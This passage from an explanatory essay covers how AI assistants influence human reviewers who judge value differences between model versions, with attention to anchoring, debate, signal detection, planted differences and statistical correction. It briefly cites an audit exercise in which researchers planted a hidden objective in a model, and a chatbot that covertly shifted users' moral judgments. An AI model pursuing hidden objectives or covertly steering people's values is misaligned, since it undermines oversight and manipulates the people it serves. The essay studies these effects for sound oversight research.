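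This advantage disappeared in a later round, when people from the same pool had had more practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with its confidence score now made people less accurate overall. A developer's regular reviewers also get practice, so help that is useful when they start might make them less accurate a few months later.

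### What could count as evidence about values

When reviewers need to know what the two versions do, an assistant can give them much the same kind of evidence as in fact-checking. For the would-be baker's question, it could collect 20 answers from each version, put the sentences about resigning side by side, and count how many answers urge resigning.

No quotation can settle whether the advice is acceptable, so the nearest equivalent may be a set of reasons on both sides. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "evaluative AI", in which a system gives evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the judgment to a person. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) examines two such designs, one in which the AI lists considerations for and against every option and another in which it lists only those against the option the user prefers. With the second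 design, a reviewer who found the newer version's advice too bold would see the reasons against that judgment.

Giving reasons can also make an assistant more persuasive. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), 165 people in Russia responded to dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group heard no suggestions. The others first heard answers that went against common moral norms, from a group of actors on a video call, an AI that gave only its choice, or an AI that added a sentence or two of justification. The "AI" was a set of recordings in a synthetic voice.

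AI answers without reasons had the least influence. The AI that gave reasons had significantly more, and its influence did not differ significantly from that of the human majority, though groups of about 40 people are too small to show that the two were equal. In the group with human actors, 56% of the answers participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% did, which suggests that the AI persuaded people rather than pressuring them.

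This evidence is tentative. The researchers measured conformity by how close people's answers came to a set of reference answers. They say the reference answers came from the control group, but in that case closeness should indicate independence rather than conformity. The experiment also paired reasons with a verdict, so it doesn't show how seeing reasons for both sides would affect people's judgments.

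A persuasive assistant could also affect later reviews. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient. Their judgments shifted in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later, although they had not noticed the chatbot's aim. A reviewer's assistant would have no such instructions, but if it described every warning as paternalistic, release after release, reviewers might come to see warnings that way even when working without it.

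### Four reviewers and one critique

Reviewers who all read the same AI analysis may not stay independent, even if the analysis leaves out the verdict. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial with a submission that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had given that submission 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Four new reviewers, who used a detailed critique from ChatGPT 5.1 that contained no score, gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

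Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the new reviewers near the borderline, because it listed so many strengths and weaknesses. Other explanations are possible, since the trial covered one paper, the two panels had different members, and only two of the new reviewers opened the paper. Even without anchoring, people who work from the same summary will probably agree more than people who each read the original.

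The critique did not determine the new ratings. When ChatGPT was asked to infer a score from the same critique, it gave the paper an 8, so the human reviewers must have weighed the points differently. Seeing the 8 first might have raised their ratings. All four found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought the critique had improved their work. But, as with the annotators' confidence, this doesn't show that their judgments were better.

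People may not be good at noticing when AI help influences their judgments. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of the participants. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. The true effect may have been small, since every paper also had human reviews. But the survey measured only what people believed about their own judgments, and the same would be true if a developer asked reviewers whether the assistant had influenced them.

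### Attitudes to AI and the cost of disagreeing

Some people are more willing than others to correct an AI assistant. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and made some wrong. About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation at least a week earlier.

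People with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of the wrong figures. They also rejected more of the right ones, but were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, although the experiment can't show that the attitudes caused it.

Recruiting only sceptics of AI as reviewers is riskier for values than for emissions, because someone who distrusts AI may also think that a chatbot should be more cautious. A panel of sceptics might then favour the more cautious version for reasons unrelated to the assistant. It seems safer for a developer to recruit people with a range of attitudes to AI and check whether their verdicts differ.

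Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, both right and wrong, with little effect on overall accuracy (68% compared with 66%). A form that asks reviewers for an explanation only when they disagree with the assistant could likewise discourage disagreement. Asking for the same explanation either way would remove that incentive to agree.

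Neither a small bonus for the most accurate participants nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a clear effect, so a developer can't assume that reviewers who see a few early mistakes will be more careful later. The kind of error made more difference. Participants corrected 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required them to understand and apply the rules for what counted as an emission. Mistakes about values are probably more like the second kind, because noticing them depends on how a reviewer interprets a word such as "manipulative".

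### Two assistants with opposite views

A second assistant that argues the opposite case might reduce the first one's influence on the reviewer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using factual claims about COVID-19, on which people had strong prior beliefs. They recruited 34 Americans whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each person judged whether a claim was true, spent three rounds questioning either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides, and then judged the claim again. The researchers picked the single adviser's side at random, so it argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

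| Prior beliefs | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Two opposed advisers | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Two opposed advisers | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. A single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so the debate's advantage over the adviser was 15.2 points for mainstream participants and only 4.7 points for sceptics. The sceptics' 4.7-point advantage could be chance. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because a direct test of whether the effect of debate depended on prior beliefs was not significant.

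The single adviser was most harmful when it argued against a participant who was right. Mainstream participants abandoned their correct answer in about 60% of these cases, and sceptics in 39%. When the adviser was right and the participant was wrong, both groups changed their minds more than 70% of the time. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but they often followed their adviser whether or not it was right.

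A real assistant should be right more than half the time, which makes the comparison unfair to the single adviser. The figures that Rahman and colleagues report can be used to estimate how good it would have to be. Participants ended up with the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, and people respond to it in the same way:

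accuracy with one adviser = 0.84 × *p* + 0.37 × (1 − *p*)

This equals the 70.1% that people achieved with debate when *p* is about 0.70. A single assistant that is right more than 70% of the time should therefore help people more than debate does. A developer can test whether an assistant reaches that level on factual claims but usually can't for values, which is a reason to prefer two opposed assistants there.

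In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, debate neither helped nor misled people. Participants had to read two long texts and could not ask questions, so many of them may have ignored the texts. The model had also not been trained to argue both sides.

Opposed assistants can also overlook the same issue. For example, they might argue about whether the baker should resign now or wait, without addressing whether a chatbot should recommend either.

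### Noise and real disagreement

Almost every form of help described here can make reviewers agree more. Whether this is an improvement depends on why they disagreed. Suppose two reviewers differ over the newer version's advice to the baker because one missed the arithmetic error. If an assistant points out the error, their views may converge for a good reason. But suppose they differ because one thinks a chatbot should protect people from risky choices and the other thinks it should respect those choices. If the assistant calls the advice "reckless" and both adopt the word, the results will no longer show their disagreement, even though they haven't resolved it.

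One way to tell real disagreement from noise is to have the same people judge the same answers again later, without help. Suppose six of ten reviewers call the newer version too bold and four do not. If nearly all of them repeat their verdicts a month later, the split is real and probably exists among users too. If many switch sides in both directions, much of the split was noise. An assistant that brings all ten to the same verdict would have hidden a real division in the first case. In the second, it might have helped them see the answers more clearly or given them all the same arbitrary verdict.

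Disagreement can also show which answers are worth a closer look. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 language models, three doctoral students in political science and a group of crowdworkers labelled a shared set of texts. Their disagreements fell mostly on the same ones, which suggests that those texts or the labelling rules were ambiguous. The researchers propose using disagreement among models to choose what people should review. A developer could do the same with pairs of answers, as long as the reviewers don't see the models' verdicts.

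Agreement among models is a weaker guide to which answers are controversial, because AI judges will agree on some answers that divide people. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the examples in a safety dataset. The paper also cites earlier work in which people disagreed more than models did.

People also disagree about what reviewers' judgments represent. In an online discussion of Google DeepMind's research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that humans are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to obtain. They suggest that AI help could counter people's biases and show them what their stated values imply. One commenter agrees that humans are the source but doubts that making people more "accurate" is a coherent goal, because their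 conclusions depend on how the arguments are framed and even on what they have been reading. The commenter would instead look for an account of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement.

An assistant's description of an answer can frame how a reviewer judges it. If a reviewer approves of the newer version's advice when the assistant calls it "encouraging" but objects to the same advice when the assistant calls it "reckless", both verdicts are weak evidence of the reviewer's values. A verdict that stays the same under both descriptions is stronger evidence, even if other reviewers firmly hold the opposite view.

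## Testing whether assistance improves a value comparison

An assistant that helps reviewers find more value differences may also lead them to report more differences that don't exist. To find out whether the assistant is worth using, a developer has to measure both effects on material where it already knows the right answer.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The hit rate is the share of real differences that reviewers report. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged cases in which they report a difference anyway. For values, each case should be a batch of answer pairs, because a value difference is a property of many answers. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, turns the two rates into two other numbers:

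d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well reviewers tell changed batches from unchanged ones, and is 0 if they are guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they need before they report a difference. The table shows an invented example.

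| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 10% | −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Aided | 70% | 35% | 0.52 + 0.39 = 0.91 | −0.07 |

The aided reviewers find more differences but discriminate slightly worse. The assistant has mainly made them more willing to report a difference. If the unaided reviewers lowered their standard until they also had a 35% false alarm rate, and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would find 74% of the differences. The developer could have found slightly more differences than the aided reviewers did by asking the unaided reviewers to mention anything they noticed.

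The assistant might still be useful if missed differences could do serious harm and reports are quick to check. If one batch in ten contains a real difference, the aided reviewers would find 30 more differences in 1,000 batches and raise 225 more false alarms.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that an overseer's accuracy can change either because they see errors better or because they have become more suspicious. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the form of AI help can shift people's decision criterion in ways that accuracy doesn't reveal. A developer who measures only accuracy could therefore miss an assistant's main effect.

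If each group in the example reviewed 100 changed and 100 unchanged batches, the margin of error on the difference in d′ would be about 0.55, far more than the gap of 0.12. A test this small would show clearly that aided reviewers report changes more often, but not whether they are worse at telling changed batches from unchanged ones.

The formula also fails when reviewers find everything or raise no false alarms. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) adds 0.5 to each count to avoid this. One model, Claude Fable 5, caught every AI-generated portrait, and the adjustment lowered its d′ from 5.50 to 3.41.

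### Planting differences of known size

To measure hits, a developer needs to plant differences, as OpenAI did with bugs for CriticGPT, and to control their size. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, took stories about male doctors, all written by one model from the same prompt, and divided them into two groups. They changed the pronouns so that half the doctors in the first group were male, compared with between 60% and 90% in the second. They then used a program that searches for words that are more common in one group. It missed the difference between 50% and 60% but found all the larger ones.

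A developer could plant value differences in a similar way. Suppose 10% of the old version's answers urge caution. The developer replaces a random 20% of its answers with ones the same model wrote when instructed to urge caution. If all the replacements urge caution, the rate rises to 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%. Repeating this with other proportions would show how large a difference has to be before reviewers notice it, with and without help.

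Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tested a difference-finding program on a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the program four times for each persona, and it identified the persona at least once in every run. On average, it did so in 65% of the contexts written to bring out a different persona.

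Such tests may be too easy. Pope and colleagues chose those 36 personas because some others don't show up reliably in free text, and an explicit instruction probably changes a model more noticeably than an ordinary update. A developer should also test subtle differences, including both increases and decreases in a given trait. If an assistant helps reviewers find 80% of increases in caution but only 40% of decreases, reporting only the overall hit rate of 60% would hide that imbalance.

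Reviewers must not know which batches contain a planted difference, and the developer can't reuse a difference once reviewers have learned what it is. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. It notes that human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know what was planted.

### Comparing a version with itself

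To measure false alarms, the developer can collect two sets of answers from the same version and present them to reviewers as if they came from different versions. Any value difference the reviewers report is a false alarm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses the same principle to test statistical methods. It builds artificial datasets from real model answers, and when it plants no effect in them, any effect a method reports is false.

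This test is needed alongside the planted differences because a high hit rate can come from over-reporting. *DiffSpot* (2026) had AI models look for changes between images of web pages, including 500 pairs that were identical. Claude Opus 4.7 reported a change in 0.4% of the identical pairs but found only 31.2% of the real changes. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash found more of the real changes but reported changes in 9% to 13% of the identical pairs.

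The same version's answers vary between runs, so reviewers also need to know how much variation to expect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had models score the actions of US presidents twice on the same day. The two scores from a Claude or Gemini model differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average, while scores from different models usually differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Scores from two settings of Claude Opus differed by 0.38 points, about as much as the two scores from each setting did. A reviewer who saw only one answer from each setting might easily have mistaken this variation for a difference in political values.

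Both model versions have to receive prompts with exactly the same wording and layout. Hedderich and colleagues gave a model 500 opinion questions in three layouts. It disagreed with about half of the opinions in two of them, but with 92% in the third, which had a double bar in place of the line break. A reviewer comparing those answers would see a real difference in stance but wrongly attribute it to different models. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) warns that standard statistical tests can also flag differences caused only by irrelevant changes to a question. A developer could run the comparison in several layouts and keep only the differences that appear in all of them.

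If the assistant lists differences, the developer can test it without new answers by randomly swapping the version labels within each pair and running the assistant again. Any systematic difference it then reports is due to chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) did something similar with records of a model's errors, shuffling them 50,000 times. In one set-up, its search program found at least one false pattern in 22.6% of the shuffles. Requiring each pattern to reappear in data that the program hadn't searched reduced this to 8.4%.

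### Who gets help, and from which assistant

The developer should randomly choose which batches reviewers judge without help. If reviewers choose when to use the assistant, they will probably use it on the hardest batches, which would make it look worse than it is. If they all work without it first, their improvement from practice will make it look better than it is.

Practice can affect reviewers' scores more than an AI assistant does. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), people looked for flaws in software requirements, once with ChatGPT and once without. Accuracy scores were about 8% higher without it, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Scores improved from the first round to the second in either order, by about 12% for people who started without ChatGPT and 7% for those who started with it. A developer who gave everyone the assistant only in the second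 round might have credited it with the whole 12%.

The developer can also divide the aided batches at random between assistants from different companies. Suppose both assistants raise the hit rate for flattery, but one also makes reviewers report a difference in moralising when they compare a version with itself. That assistant probably applies a broader definition of moralising than the reviewers do. A developer that tested only that assistant might conclude that AI help in general causes false alarms about moralising.

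### Judging before seeing the help

Reviewers can also judge first and see the assistant's output afterwards, as the students in Kunar's study did with marked mammograms. This should reduce anchoring, and it gives the developer an unaided judgment for every batch.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when reviewers see an AI's assessment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its assessment from the start also reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

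On the findings where experts were most likely to agree, participants who judged first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same (90% and 91%), and both groups spent around 190 seconds on each image. The groups were small, so only large differences would have been clear.

The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgments, equal to 5% of the number of cases in which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful, although it was more accurate than they were. A value reviewer might similarly record that nothing has changed and then ignore an assistant that correctly points out a difference.

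Other experiments found similar trade-offs. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judging legal cases were more accurate if they gave their verdict before seeing incorrect AI advice. Seeing correct advice first seemed to help in one experiment, but the effect was not significant in a larger one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they consulted an AI system first, 82% when they used it for a second opinion and 75% without it. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, but consulting the AI first was significantly better for final diagnoses and next steps.

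Whether reviewers should judge before or after seeing the AI's assistance may depend on how much time they have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people who were short of time wrote better essays with early access to a language model, while people who had enough time did better if they worked alone first. A developer who wants reviewers to judge first should give them enough time to read the answers properly.

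### Logging changes by direction

If reviewers judge before seeing the assistant's answer, the developer can see which way the assistant shifts their judgments. When the developer knows the right answer, it can sort the cases in which reviewer and assistant disagreed into the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes.

| First judgment | Assistant | Reviewer keeps the judgment | Reviewer changes it |
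|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

Cases in which the reviewer and the assistant agreed from the start reveal nothing about reliance, because the reviewer may have ignored the assistant.

For a real version pair, the developer usually doesn't know which judgements are right, but it can compare the changes reviewers make after seeing the assistant's output with those they make in the same-version test. Suppose reviewers change "no difference" to "the new version moralises more" in 24 of 100 real batches, and make the opposite change in 3. If the figures are 20 and 2 when both sets of answers come from the old version, most of the changes in the real batches probably reflect the assistant's habits. In both tests, the developer should show the two sets in random order and give the assistant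 the same information about them.

### Combining ratings without showing them

An assistant can't influence reviewers who never see its output. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, tested one way to use AI ratings without showing them to the human reviewers. The AI rater judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. The system accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people.

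The AI rater alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of people judged 80.6% correctly. Dividing the work between them raised accuracy to 89.3%. The gain came from the 280 difficult sentences, where people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. When people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found, the combined accuracy was 91.3%, though some of this improvement may have come from practice. Google DeepMind chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

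This method assumes that each case has a right answer and that the AI is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Both assumptions may be false for values. Google DeepMind acknowledges that there may be no good way to collect reliable labels for moral questions. An AI judge can give the same verdict 50 times on a question that divides people, and the system would then never send that question to a human reviewer. A developer could reduce this risk by having people review a random sample of the cases in which the judge is confident.

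Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simpler arrangement. A person and an AI system judge each case independently, and when the two disagree, a second person decides. They compared this with showing people the AI's advice, using ten datasets on tasks such as detecting skin cancer and fake videos. This arrangement was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

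The advantage of independent judgment over advice depends on how often the AI is right. Independent judgment was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Given those differences, independent judgment is more accurate overall only if the AI is right in more than about 53% of cases. In these datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

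For contested values, this arrangement lets the AI decide the outcome whenever the two people disagree. Suppose 60% of reviewers think the new version's advice is too bold. If the AI's verdict is always "not too bold", the outcome is "too bold" only when both people say so, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If the AI's verdict is always "too bold", only one person has to agree, and the figure rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. The same reviewers would seem to approve of the new version's advice or reject it, depending on which AI the developer used. The method is safer for factual questions, such as whether an answer urges the user to resign.

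### Correcting AI scores with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't try to settle each case. It uses many AI scores to estimate an average, and a small human sample to correct for the AI's bias. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, apply it to rankings of language models. For a comparison of just two versions, their equation reduces to:

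estimate = λ × (average AI score on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × AI score) on the human sample

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the AI judge. When λ is 1, the estimate is the judge's average plus the average gap between the human labels and the judge's scores.

Suppose an AI judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks the new version as more cautious in 62% of them. Reviewers who haven't seen its picks label another 400 random pairs. On these 400, the reviewers pick the new version 53% of the time and the judge picks it 61% of the time. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 62% + (53% − 61%), or 54%.

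Combining the judge's labels with the human labels reduces the margin of error. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of about 4.9 percentage points. If the judge and the reviewers agree on 84% of the pairs, the combined estimate has a margin of 4.0 points. The best weight in this case, about 0.67, reduces the margin to 3.6 points, which would require about 730 human labels without the judge. With that weight, the estimate would be just under 54%.

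Sargent and colleagues calculate the weight from the data. If the judge's scores are useless, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. With a large enough sample, adding the judge should not make the estimate less precise. They also prove that an imperfect judge can't completely replace random human sampling. The method has to adjust if some pairs are more likely than others to reach a reviewer.

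A simpler use of the scores may be enough. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using them to organise the human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the full cost. To organise the sample, a developer could sort the pairs by the judge's score and have reviewers label some from each part of the range.

Prediction-powered inference handles disagreement better than routing does, because it doesn't need a right answer for each pair. If reviewers are split 54 to 46, the estimate can reflect that split. But the people who provide the labels set the standard. If 70% of one group of users and 40% of another would call the new version too cautious, an equal sample of both would give 55%, which doesn't describe either group. The developer should choose the groups in advance and make a separate estimate for each.

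The estimate also reflects the judgments reviewers gave, which may differ from those they would give after more thought. In their online discussion, Bridgers and colleagues distinguish the answers people give under conditions such as time pressure from those they would endorse under the best conditions. No statistical correction can infer the second from the first. If reviewers have seen the judge's scores and adopted them, the gap between the human labels and those scores will be close to zero, and the method won't correct the judge's bias.

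### The nearest direct evidence

A non-exhaustive search of research preprints found no experiment that gave reviewers AI help to find value differences between model versions and measured both hits and false alarms. The closest was a study by Hedderich and colleagues, who asked 50 people to describe differences between two groups of ten short texts written by a language model. They excluded three participants. The groups differed in a doctor's gender in one task and in the crops on a farm in the other. Each participant did one task unaided and the other with a hint from the word-finding program, such as "maize, beans".

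Without the hint, fewer than 60% of participants noticed the difference in gender, and only 25% noticed the difference in crops. The hint significantly raised both percentages and reduced the average time for the farm texts from 301 to 207 seconds. The crops were the only systematic difference between the farm texts, but 54% of participants without the hint and 43% of those with it reported others, such as the size of the farm.

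This is encouraging because the help raised the hit rate without any sign of more false alarms. But the hints were always right and nearly revealed the answer, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance. Every pair of groups contained a real difference, so there was no same-version test for calculating d′. Differences in crops or in a fictional doctor's gender are also easier to identify than a change in how a model weighs caution against freedom.

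The studies of comparison tools by Gero and colleagues and Kahng and colleagues leave larger gaps, since neither reported whether people's findings were correct.

A developer could run the missing experiment with a moderate amount of reviewer time. If hit and false-alarm rates are similar to those in the invented example, the experiment would need about 250 planted and 250 same-version batches in each condition, with and without help, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.5 in d′. That makes 1,000 judgments in total, or somewhat more if each reviewer's judgments tend to resemble one another. At ten minutes a batch, ten reviewers would need a little over two working days each.
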